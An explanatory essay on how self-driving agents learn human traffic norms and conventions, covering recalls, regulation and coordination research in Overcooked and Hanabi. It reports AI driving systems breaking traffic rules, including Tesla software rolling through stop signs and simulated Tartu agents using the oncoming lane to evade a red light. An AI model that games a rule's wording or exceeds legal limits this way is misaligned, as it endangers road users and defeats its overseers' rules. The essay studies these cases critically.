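The practice has a clear function on streets with one lane each way, where a car waiting to turn left blocks the cars behind it. Suppose eight cars are stuck behind it and ten oncoming cars need 20 seconds to clear the junction. If the turning car waits, nine cars lose 20 seconds each, or 180 seconds in total. If it goes first and takes 3 seconds, the ten oncoming cars lose 30 seconds in total. The car could also get through if drivers let it turn at the end of the green light, so the timing is partly arbitrary.

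The driver who turns gains time and only has to believe that the other will wait. The driver who waits loses 3 seconds, so she needs a reason beyond her expectation of what others do. She is following a social norm if she waits because she thinks local drivers would blame her for not waiting, but if she waits only because a car is about to cross in front of her, she is avoiding a crash.

#### Flashing headlights to give way

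In Britain, a driver who flashes their headlights at a waiting car usually means "go ahead". In Italy and several other countries, the same flash often means "I'm coming through". The signal is a convention in the strict sense because either meaning would work if everyone shared it, and a driver who wants to communicate has reason to use the local one whether or not anybody thinks they ought to. Unlike the choice of signal, giving way to the other car may be a matter of courtesy, and so of norms.

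The official rule differs from practice here too. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, and never to assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed.

#### Creeping forward at a four-way stop

At an American four-way stop, drivers go in order of arrival, and the driver on the right goes first if two arrive together. When the order is unclear, one of them often rolls forward a little to show that they mean to go. This signal is less arbitrary than a flash of the headlights, because a car has to move forward to cross anyway, so rolling forward could hardly come to mean that the driver is yielding.

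The order in which cars go at a four-way stop is both a law and a norm, since a driver who jumps the queue can expect others to object. Inching forward is only a way to settle who goes first when the order is unclear. A car that isn't programmed to recognize this can get stuck. The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's test cars had failed to get through a four-way stop in 2009 because it kept waiting for the other cars to stop completely while their drivers inched forward. Google later programmed its cars to inch forward too.

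#### Driving slightly over the limit with the traffic

Many drivers go slightly over the limit when the cars around them do. If they would slow down in slower traffic, this is not just a habit, because their preference depends on what others do. Philosophers call this a descriptive norm, and it need not depend on what others think the drivers ought to do. A driver who speeds up only because the car behind is flashing its lights may instead be responding to a normative expectation.

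Watching how people drive on an empty road helps to separate the explanations, because someone who drives at the same illegal speed there is following neither kind of norm.

#### Rolling through stop signs

A driver who rolls through an empty junction at walking pace instead of stopping saves a few seconds, whatever other drivers do there. Few people would blame the driver for stopping completely, except perhaps an impatient driver behind. By Bicchieri's test, rolling through is normally a habit, and it is illegal however common it is.

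A behaviour's frequency alone doesn't show that it is a norm. Suppose 70% of the drivers in a set of recordings roll through a stop sign. An agent trained on them by behavioural cloning learns to roll through about 70% of the time, and if it always chooses the most likely action, it rolls through every time. Behavioural cloning would copy a norm, a convention or an illegal habit equally well.

Some norms also shape behaviour by leading people to avoid situations where they would have to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone so that they wouldn't have to share their prey. An observer who saw no sharing might wrongly conclude that there was no norm of sharing. Similarly, a driver who stares straight ahead to avoid noticing someone trying to merge may be doing so because there is a norm of letting people in.

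### How drivers signal by moving

Several researchers have studied these interactions by watching videos closely. In *The Trouble with Autopilots*, Brown and Laurier (2017) used publicly available footage of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and of Google's self-driving car. They examined how the people inside and drivers of other cars interpreted each vehicle's movements.

In one Tesla video that Brown analysed, the driver of a silver car offered the Tesla a space in front. The Tesla at first appeared to refuse it, then moved in at the last second. This caused no crash and might not have been a problem for another computer-driven car, but the driver of the silver car could have found both the apparent refusal and the late move rude. The Tesla's driver admitted on camera to having cut in.

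For a larger study, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked at 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, most of it filmed by enthusiasts inside self-driving cars. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the cars' main difficulty was yielding. They often failed to recognise when to give way and when someone was giving way to them.

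One video shows a family of four at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no crosswalk. The exchange went wrong step by step:

1. The car slowed as it approached, which usually means that the driver is offering to wait.
2. The two adults waved it on, declining the offer.
3. The car stopped next to them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds, which renewed the offer.
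4. The family accepted and stepped into the road.
5. The car started moving, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

Slowing, stopping and starting were each reasonable ways to treat people beside a road, but their order and timing were wrong. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains that drivers combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. A car that stops whenever it is unsure is therefore still communicating, and a stop in the wrong place can invite people to walk in front of it.

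These studies show what kinds of misunderstanding occur, but not how often. People are more likely to upload a strange encounter than an ordinary one, and the researchers analysed scenes in detail rather than counting them. The software has also changed since 2023, but Brown described the problem as unsolved in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), which presents a project on how drivers use speed to show what they intend.

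The signals also differ between places. IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* describes pedestrians in the Boston area who take a lack of interaction as a sign that the driver hasn't seen them, and people in parts of New York City who deliberately avoid eye contact to force the other side to yield. These are one writer's observations, not measurements. If they are right, a car that has learned in Boston to treat averted eyes as inattention would misread some New Yorkers.

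### From "drivers do this" to "the agent should do this"

Bicchieri describes a strong human tendency to conclude that whatever people usually do is right. Designers who train an agent on recorded traffic make the same inference if they treat every difference from the recordings as an error. In *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda for teaching machines what people mean by "should", Demski accepts that people's actual behaviour contains a lot of information about norms but denies that norms can be learned from behaviour alone.

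A field experiment in Portland, Oregon, shows why the inference fails. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015), Goddard, Kahn and Adkins had Black and white men wait to cross at the same crosswalk. About twice as many cars passed the Black pedestrians before one stopped, and they waited 32% longer. An agent that accurately imitated those drivers would discriminate too. Hardly anyone would defend this discrimination as a norm, and it doesn't help road users coordinate.

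The five cases are easier to decide if predicting a behaviour and copying it are treated as separate tasks. An agent in Pittsburgh should predict that an oncoming car may turn left as soon as the light changes. It can legally wait and let the car turn, but making the same turn itself would mean relying on a stranger to give up a legal right of way. The agent should also know what a flash of the headlights probably means, but still check that the other car is stopping. Creeping forward at a four-way stop is worth copying, since it gives other drivers useful information and can be lawful after a full stop.

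Speeding with the traffic is a harder case, because a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else passes it creates differences in speed, which can be dangerous. Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer of Google's project, told Reuters in 2014 that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 miles per hour for this reason. The argument supports speeding only to match surrounding traffic, not wherever human drivers speed. It also weakens as automated cars become common, because more of the traffic they match will be other automated cars.

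#### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla put the inference into practice in October 2020, when it let a test version of its Full Self-Driving software roll through four-way stops. The car could pass the sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

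The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) objected that failing to stop raises the risk of a crash. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

Nearly all of Tesla's conditions for rolling through a stop sign depended on what the car had detected, and a full stop gives a car more time to detect what it has missed. The Tartu agents had the same weakness at stop signs. Tesla's defenders could point out that its conditions were stricter than those most human drivers apply. But a driver who rolls through a stop sign makes one decision at one junction, while a software setting repeats it across many cars wherever the conditions are met, including any place where the designers misjudged the risk.

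#### Waymo and the officer at the junction

In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had to correct nearly the opposite problem. A car that obeys posted rules can still go wrong if a person has temporarily replaced them. One recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The Waymo followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

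An instruction to stop remains in force when a passing truck hides the officer. In the temporal logic used earlier for traffic rules, a designer could write

G (officer signals stop → (car stays stopped U officer releases it)),

where U means "until". A simpler rule, under which the car stays stopped only while it can see the signal, works in most cases but fails behind the truck. The public accounts don't say how Waymo's software represented the instruction, so the formula illustrates the problem and not the company's solution. Even the better rule needs an exception for an officer who walks away without waving the car on.

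Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that the person waving might not be a police officer, or that an officer might send the car onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive. A ranking of rules can place an officer's instruction above a red light, but the car still has to recognise who has the authority to direct it.

The second recall covered closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. In another freeway incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan recalls first meeting one without knowing what it was, but slowing down and staying behind the police on the common-sense assumption that an officer swerving with lights on didn't want to be passed.

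Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That can be true despite these failures, because rolling roadblocks and officers directing traffic are rare. They have little effect on an average crash rate, and recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of how people respond to them.

### What the law asks of automated cars

California's rules for deploying driverless cars require the manufacturer to certify that the technology is designed to follow the state's vehicle code and local traffic rules, except when breaking them is necessary for the safety of the occupants or other road users. This narrow exception covers swerving across the centre line to avoid a child, but not a rolling stop to save three seconds, even if most drivers nearby do the same.

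California took longer to arrange enforcement against cars without drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can also restrict a company's permit. In November it barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars' repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

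The federal regulator, NHTSA, can seek a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect and can investigate whether the remedy worked. In November 2026, it opened such an inquiry into robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed its fix.

The test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is whether a car can drive itself "safely and legally". Driving legally means having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

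"Careful and competent" describes how people should drive. Many drivers fall short of that standard, so a policy that matched the average driver in a set of recordings could too. The standard still leaves room for judgement about unwritten rules. In a 2018 consultation before the act, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland asked whether an automated car should ever exceed the speed limit, mount the pavement or edge forward through pedestrians. A careful driver might edge forward to get past a crowd that would otherwise never clear, but an automated car that did so readily would frighten people.

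### Learning norms instead of values

Some researchers see norms as a promising target for AI safety in general. Rohin Shah made the case in *Following human norms* (2019). Value learning usually aims to infer what people ultimately want, so that a machine can pursue it. Shah proposes the more modest aim of learning what people expect each other not to do.

Shah starts from the premise that ordinary AI research already makes systems better at achieving goals, while catastrophe comes from a system that doesn't know what to avoid. People solve a similar problem with norms. Someone who hires a cleaner doesn't write "don't break the vases" into the contract, because both sides rely on shared unwritten rules. Shah argues that these rules should be easier to learn than values, because people can't define their own values well, but even children pick up their society's norms. Researchers also have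 plenty of familiar examples against which to check a machine. Humans would keep control of the larger decisions.

Norms and values need separate treatment. For example, we can't work out which side of the road drivers use just from knowing that they value a safe arrival. *Societal and technological progress*, an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes a related point about alignment by criticising the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information would come to agree.

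A serious objection is that a machine may follow the wording of a norm but defeat its purpose. The Tartu agents did this when they used the oncoming lane to get around a red light. They would have avoided the detour if they had understood why people stop at red lights, but that seems to require some grasp of what people value, which the proposal was meant to do without. Shah accepts that fixed norms would probably lead to such evasions, but suggests that norms that keep changing with the world might not.

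Driving norms can change, and an agent has to notice when they do. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI should adapt to the changing normative systems of human groups, and that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. An agent must also decide whose behaviour counts as evidence of a new norm. If drivers in one district begin to ignore a new crosswalk, this could be the start of a new norm or just widespread lawbreaking.

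Norms may also depend on human limitations. Drivers let others merge partly because nobody can judge a gap perfectly, so everyone leaves some margin. A car with much faster reactions could push into every gap that a person would have to leave, without ever causing a crash. Each merge might look like a bold human driver's, but a large fleet of such cars would make ordinary drivers give way far more often. Cars that always stop for people create the reverse problem, because pedestrians who learn this can step out whenever they like. In both cases, the norm the agent learned from people changes once enough agents follow it.

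## Can simulated partners replace human ones?

Researchers can train an agent with simulated partners that behave in many different ways, and hope that it will fit in with people it has never observed. In cooperative games, this often works when partners mainly have to keep out of each other's way, but it works badly when people share an arbitrary code that the agent doesn't know. The evidence comes from simulated kitchens and card games, where players lose a few points for a wrong guess.

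### The argument for training without people

Suppose parked cars narrow a street so much that only one car fits through at a time, and two drivers meet there. One has to pull into a gap, and local drivers have an unwritten norm about who does. The case for learning such a norm without human data has five premises:

1. The norm solves a problem that drivers face.
2. The simulator contains whatever makes the norm a good solution, such as limited sight, reaction times and the cost of waiting.
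3. If several solutions would work, a varied set of training partners covers them.
4. By training with these partners, the agent learns to recognise which solution a partner is using.
5. This skill carries over to people.

If all five are true, the agent doesn't need to know the local norm in advance, because it can work it out from the first few cars it meets.

#### The norm solves a problem

Some norms, such as waiting for a car to make the Pittsburgh left, don't help the driver who follows them. An agent trained only to shorten its own trips would have no reason to wait.

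Designers could change the reward so that each agent earns points for reducing everyone's average delay, which favours norms that save time overall. They could also take points from an agent whenever another driver honks at it, but then they have to specify what drivers honk at, which requires information about local people. It is therefore more plausible that simulated partners can replace human ones for norms that save time or prevent crashes than for courtesies.

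#### The simulator contains the reason for the norm

On a narrow hill, drivers might let uphill traffic go first because a heavy vehicle is hard to restart on a slope. A simulator with only flat roads gives agents no reason to prefer this rule to its opposite. Similarly, the Tartu agents may have ignored stop lines because buildings didn't block their view of other cars.

Designers can add missing features once they notice them. Pal and colleagues' agents, for example, obeyed traffic signals more when their sensors were unreliable. But realistic values for human sight, reaction time and impatience come from measuring people, so training with simulated partners still uses some human data, though a few averages are much easier to collect than thousands of recorded trips.

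#### Varied partners cover the alternatives

A common way to get varied partners is to train many of them separately, so that chance leads them to different conventions. If a convention emerges in half of all runs, 32 runs will almost certainly include it. If it emerges in 1 run in 100, the chance that none of the 32 produces it is 0.99³², or about 72%. More runs don't help with a convention that self-play never reaches. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's stag hunt, every self-play run ended with both agents gathering plants, so even a thousand such partners would probably not include a hunter.

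Simulated partners can also miss most combinations of driving habits. Ten habits with two forms each can combine in 1,024 ways, and 32 partners can show at most about 3% of them. The agent doesn't have to meet every combination if it can respond to each habit separately, because both forms of each habit will very likely appear among the 32 partners. This works for habits that don't depend on each other.

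Designers can also create variety deliberately. Gigaflow gives its simulated drivers different reward weights, although one network controls them all, so they may still share conventions. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that more varied partners often aren't enough for reliable cooperation with strangers. Their method blocks some situations in a game to create many virtual versions of it, which exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners. They report that agents trained this way also cooperate well with people.

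#### The agent recognises its partner's convention

A widely used form of this training keeps the partners' policies fixed while the agent learns to respond to them, which teaches the agent to follow. Two such agents could meet on the narrow street and each wait for the other to go first. Training with partners that also adapt could teach an agent when to lead.

A partner may also reveal its convention too late. If both cars travel at 30 km/h, they close a 50-metre gap in 3 seconds. As on the two-car road, the agent can gain time by slowing down at the first few meetings.

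#### The skill carries over to people

Simulated partners usually learn by maximising a reward, but people get bored, misread situations and care about things the reward leaves out. Only experiments can show whether an agent copes with this difference, and researchers have run many in a cooking game.

### Experiments in Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple two-player version. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

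The researchers designed five kitchens. In one, Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop. They do equally well if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they go in different directions. Of the choices cooks face in the five kitchens, this one is the most like choosing whether to drive on the left or the right.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half the recordings to train a model of human play by behavioural cloning, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. For comparison, they trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents that learned together.

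Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. In the ring, the rivals usually acted as if movement would go in one direction for a given part of the task. They kept colliding with anyone who went the other way until that person gave in.

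Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play can beat human experts at competitive games such as Go but fail when an agent has to cooperate with people. An opponent's mistake helps the agent, whereas a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one example, an agent that expects perfect play chooses a branch worth 8 points, but its partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

#### A population of simulated partners

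In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to get the same benefit without recordings. They motivate their method, Fictitious Co-Play, with the example of two agents that meet face to face and can pass on either side. They argue that a good partner should switch sides if the human clearly prefers one.

The researchers first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each, one untrained, one half-trained and one fully trained. They then froze these 96 policies and trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them as partners. The partners follow different conventions because they come from separate training runs, and they vary in skill because they were saved at different points in training.

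In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different types of agent. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other type, including an agent trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner, although its lead over the human-model agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

This result shows that varied partners can be more useful than a small amount of human data. The human model learned from half of a set of five recorded games per kitchen, so it is unclear how the method would compare with a model trained on thousands of games.

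Experience with unskilled partners seems to have contributed much of the benefit. The agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups when paired with a stand-in for a human player. This fell to 4.7 when the researchers left the untrained and half-trained versions out of its training. Adding separate runs helped less. The agent delivered 8.4 soups with 4 runs and 10.8 with 128, barely more than with 32.

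#### Partners who want something else

Strouse and colleagues warn that their method, Fictitious Co-Play, may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

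Training simulated partners from different random starts doesn't produce one who likes tomatoes if onion soup scores better. The paper therefore recommends training with partners that have varied preferences, including preferences that lower the score. A driving equivalent would be a simulated driver who would rather wait a minute than squeeze through a tight gap. Designers still have to think of the preferences real drivers have.

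*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, an agent trained with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. With 25 users in Coordination Ring, it was the only agent tested to exceed 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner. When the researchers compared the users' play with the trained conventions, they found one likely match in 2,349 of 5,000 situations. The rest didn't clearly match any, either because the users weren't following a convention or because the situation didn't call for one.

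#### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary self-play but constantly changed the kitchen, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. An agent trained this way can't rely on a memorised sequence of steps.

In a small game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. On a fixed grid, pairs trained through self-play learn habits such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fail with a partner that learned the reverse. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play can work with unfamiliar partners on that grid but fail when the squares move. An agent trained on varied grids scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid it had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955.

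The researchers then tested agents with 80 people in two of the original kitchens. The agent trained on varied kitchens had not trained in either, though its main rivals had. It still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. However, people rated the agent trained on varied kitchens as less frustrating and more adaptable, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way.

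Such a norm would be useful on the narrow street, but training on varied roads can't teach an agent which side to drive on, because "keep left" works on every two-way road if others do the same, unlike "red goes up", which stops working when the squares move.

#### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A human model behaves less predictably than a copy of the agent, so training with it exposes the agent to more situations, which might help even if the model didn't resemble people at all. They thought this explanation unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found evidence for it in *OvercookedV2*.

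They paired agents from separate self-play runs and saved every tenth situation from the games. They then started more self-play from these situations, without training agents from different runs together. The table gives the average scores in the three kitchens where strangers had done badly.

| Kitchen | Strangers, ordinary self-play | Strangers, added starting points | Own partner, added starting points |
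|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 269 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 200 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 184 |

Most of the failures therefore came from unfamiliar situations, and good results in these kitchens are weak evidence that an agent can handle clashing conventions. The largest remaining gap is in the ring, where two directions work equally well. All of these partners were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty with people also comes from unfamiliar situations.

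Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which only one cook can see which soup to make, so the cooks have to communicate. In two of these kitchens, that cook has no reliable way to show the other the recipe, but both find out whether a delivery was correct. They can succeed by inventing a code as they play. For example, one puts an onion on the counter, the other guesses what it means, and the result of the delivery shows whether the guess was right. None of the tested methods, including other-play and Fictitious Co-Play, produced cooks that did this well with strangers.

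### Off-belief learning

In Hanabi, a card game in which players depend on hints about their own cards, experienced players give hints extra meanings, such as "this card is safe to play". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name that trains agents to cooperate without inventing such meanings.

The designer chooses a starting policy, π₀, which is usually random play. The agent then learns a new policy, π₁, under two assumptions. Every action so far came from π₀, and every action from now on will come from π₁. If *Q*(*a*) is the average total reward after action *a* under these assumptions, the agent chooses *a* with a probability proportional to

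exp(*Q*(*a*) / *T*),

where a small *T* makes it choose the best action almost every time. A random player would be equally likely to give a hint whatever else was true. A hint that a card is green therefore conveys only that it is green.

The earlier cat-or-dog game shows how this works. In the original version, the first player can also stop the game for 1 point, and the second can decline to guess for 0.5. A random first player would switch on the light equally often for either animal, so the light wouldn't reveal which animal it is. A guess would then earn 0 on average, so the second player takes the 0.5. The first player therefore removes the wall, which guarantees 5 points. In the experiment, separately trained agents all learned to do this and scored 5 together, while self-play agents scored either 10 or −10 with partners they hadn't trained with.

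Designers can repeat the process with π₁ as the new starting policy. The next agent assumes that its partner has been sharing useful facts, and draws slightly bolder conclusions from hints. These are average Hanabi scores out of 25:

| Agent | With its own partner | With agents from other runs | With a bot cloned from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, one round | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
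| Off-belief learning, four rounds | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The scores with the cloned bot support the case for training without people, since off-belief learning used no human games.

#### Why it can't choose a side of the road

Hu and colleagues acknowledge an exception that applies to the two-driver game. If both players move at once and the game then ends, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and may settle on either equilibrium. They suggest treating one player as moving first, without the other seeing that move.

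In the two-driver case, the driver who moves second assumes that the other chose a side at random, so left and right are each worth ½ and the formula gives each a probability of ½. The driver who moves first then has no reason to prefer either side. Every training run now produces the same policy, but it is the coin-tossing equilibrium, in which half of all meetings end in a crash.

If π₀ were a model of local drivers who keep right, the second driver would almost always keep right, and so would the first. The method can use this information about the local convention but has to get it from another source.

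### Human-like partners in Hanabi

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, created a standard test with human-like bots. They first cloned human play from 101,096 two-player games on hanab.live. They then improved the clones by human-regularised self-play, which penalises departures from the cloned behaviour. Other researchers have used this method in the board game Diplomacy. Anyone can test an agent with the bots, but the team released only 1,858 of the games for training.

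| Agent | Human games used | Average score with the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a human model | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning | 0 | 21.04 |
| Trained with a human model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 14.01 |
| Other-play | 0 | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 0 | 10.16 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning did better than every method that used the small set of human games, but not as well as training with a model built from the full set. This top score probably overstates the value of human data, because the bots were built from the same recordings as the model. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than off-belief learning, even though it trained with 144 saved partners. Random variation among partners had been enough for small kitchens but did not prepare the agent for the way people use hints.

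### The results from 2026

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) train agents to attend to the same prominent objects as their partners. Because these objects are part of the scene, separately trained agents can use them as shared reference points without agreeing on a code. The researchers report better coordination with unknown partners.

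Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, obtained the best results so far on the OvercookedV2 kitchens. They gave large language models the rules of a game and asked for a program that would play well with independently written partners. In each run, the model spent up to two hours writing programs, testing them with copies of themselves and revising them, without ever seeing another run's program. The table compares scores in the two kitchens where partners have to invent a code for communicating during play.

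| Method | Simple kitchen: own partner | Simple kitchen: strangers | Wide kitchen: own partner | Wide kitchen: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35 | 6 | 95 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

The programs signalled their intended convention, detected when a partner departed from it and switched to a different convention. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to recognise and adopt a stranger's convention. The result also goes well beyond what Hayler and colleagues found with older models, which wrote their programs in one attempt.

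The result is weaker evidence that agents can coordinate without human data, because language models learn from human writing. Two models may coordinate partly because they learned the same ideas about what an action usually means. Chirra and colleagues checked for simple memorisation and found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs did better with strangers than every earlier method in the comparison. They couldn't separate the effect of general knowledge from that of practice.

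The Hanabi experiments show more clearly what an agent lacks when it doesn't know the local conventions. They used the human-like bots from the 2025 challenge and a bot that volunteers wrote to follow a published set of conventions. The volunteers' bot scores 21.05 when it plays with a copy of itself.

| Agent | With the human-like bots | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 19.70 | 5.19 |
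| Claude Fable 5.1, without the conventions | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions in writing | 18.17 | 20.25 |

Off-belief learning worked adequately with the human-like bots but failed with the convention-following bot. A likely reason is that the human-like bots learned from players with many styles and can react when a partner does something unexpected, whereas the other bot applies its conventions strictly. An agent that does well with tolerant partners may therefore still not know their conventions. A written description of the conventions removed most of the difference.

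### From kitchens to roads

A wrong guess can do far more harm on a road than in a game, so an agent needs much stronger evidence before it acts on one. Suppose that on the narrow street, going first gains 1 point if the other driver waits and loses *L* points if they don't, while waiting scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the other driver waits, going first is better only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

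Suppose the odds that a driver will wait start even, and that each cue, such as a slight slowing, is four times as likely from a driver who will wait as from one who won't. After *n* independent cues, the odds are 4ⁿ to 1. In a kitchen, where *L* might be 1, a single cue is enough. If a crash loses 100 points, the odds have to exceed 100 to 1, which takes four cues, and an agent may have only 3 seconds to observe them. It also can't learn by trial and error, which is how the cooks learned when they delivered the wrong soup.

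The tests with people are also too short to measure safety. Strouse and colleagues' participants played for 38 hours in total across all the agents. At 50 km/h, an American driver would go more than 16,000 hours, on average, between police-reported crashes. An average score can also hide both rare failures and the human player's help. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to step aside for stubborn agents. Other drivers might do the same for a badly behaved car, making it look more competent than it is.

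The two cooks in a kitchen also share the same reward, while two drivers on a narrow street would each prefer to go first. An agent that has learned to follow its partner's lead could wait a long time in a gap while other drivers go first. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe coordination with people in real-world settings.

Roads are easier than games in one respect, because drivers in one town share many habits, while a Hanabi player may meet a partner with unfamiliar habits in every game. An agent can combine evidence from hundreds of cars, including those it only watches. If most local drivers pull in when they are nearer the gap, it could learn this in a day without risking a crash.

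Arbitrary signals are harder to learn this way, because they may be rare and their meaning depends on what the driver intended. If simulated drivers flash their headlights to mean either "go ahead" or "I'm coming through", an agent trained with them could learn to wait until the other car stops. That would be safe in both Britain and Italy, but slower than knowing what the flash means in each country.

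## How much human driving data is needed

Half an hour of recorded driving can make self-play agents drive much more like people, at least in ordinary simulated traffic. The agents learn by practising with each other rather than by copying the recordings, but they lose reward when they depart from a model of the recorded drivers. In a 2026 experiment, this cut the collisions agents caused in recorded human traffic by two-thirds. However, the agents also relied on human data beyond that half hour, and the recorded drivers couldn't react to them.

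### Why copying alone falls short

A behavioural clone's small mistakes can lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover, and the damage grows with the length of the trip. Suppose a clone chooses an action ten times a second and makes one mistake in 1,000 choices. Each mistake spoils only a single step if the clone recovers at once, but it also spoils the rest of the trip if it leaves the clone somewhere too unfamiliar for it to drive properly.

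| Trip | Steps spoiled on average, with recovery | Steps spoiled on average, without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds (90 steps) | 0.09 | 4 |
| 90 seconds (900 steps) | 0.9 | 307 |

If the agent never recovers from an error, a trip ten times as long has about 77 times as many spoiled steps. For an error rate ε and a trip of *H* steps, the loss can grow as fast as ε*H*², up to a maximum of *H*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning method can avoid this growth in the worst case without further assumptions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes, however, that cloning often works well in practice and that its difficulty varies by task.

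Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone of human drivers that predicted 97–99% of their recorded actions correctly. When it drove one car in new scenes among replayed human drivers, it reached its goal in only 44% of cases, left the road in 19% and hit another vehicle in 14%. Noisy recordings explain some of these failures, since even replaying the drivers' own actions took more than 12% of cars off the road.

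### A penalty for departing from human behaviour

Human-regularised self-play uses the clone as a guide instead of letting it drive. It has three steps:

1. Train a model τ on the recordings by behavioural cloning. For a situation *o*, τ(*a* | *o*) is the predicted probability that a person takes action *a*.
2. Freeze the model, so that later training can't change it.
3. Train the agent's policy π by self-play to maximise

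average reward − λ × *D*, where *D* = Σ τ(*a* | *o*) × log [τ(*a* | *o*) / π(*a* | *o*)].

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The sum runs over all possible actions, and training averages *D* over the situations the agent encounters. *D* is 0 when the agent's probabilities match the model's, and the weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes a difference.

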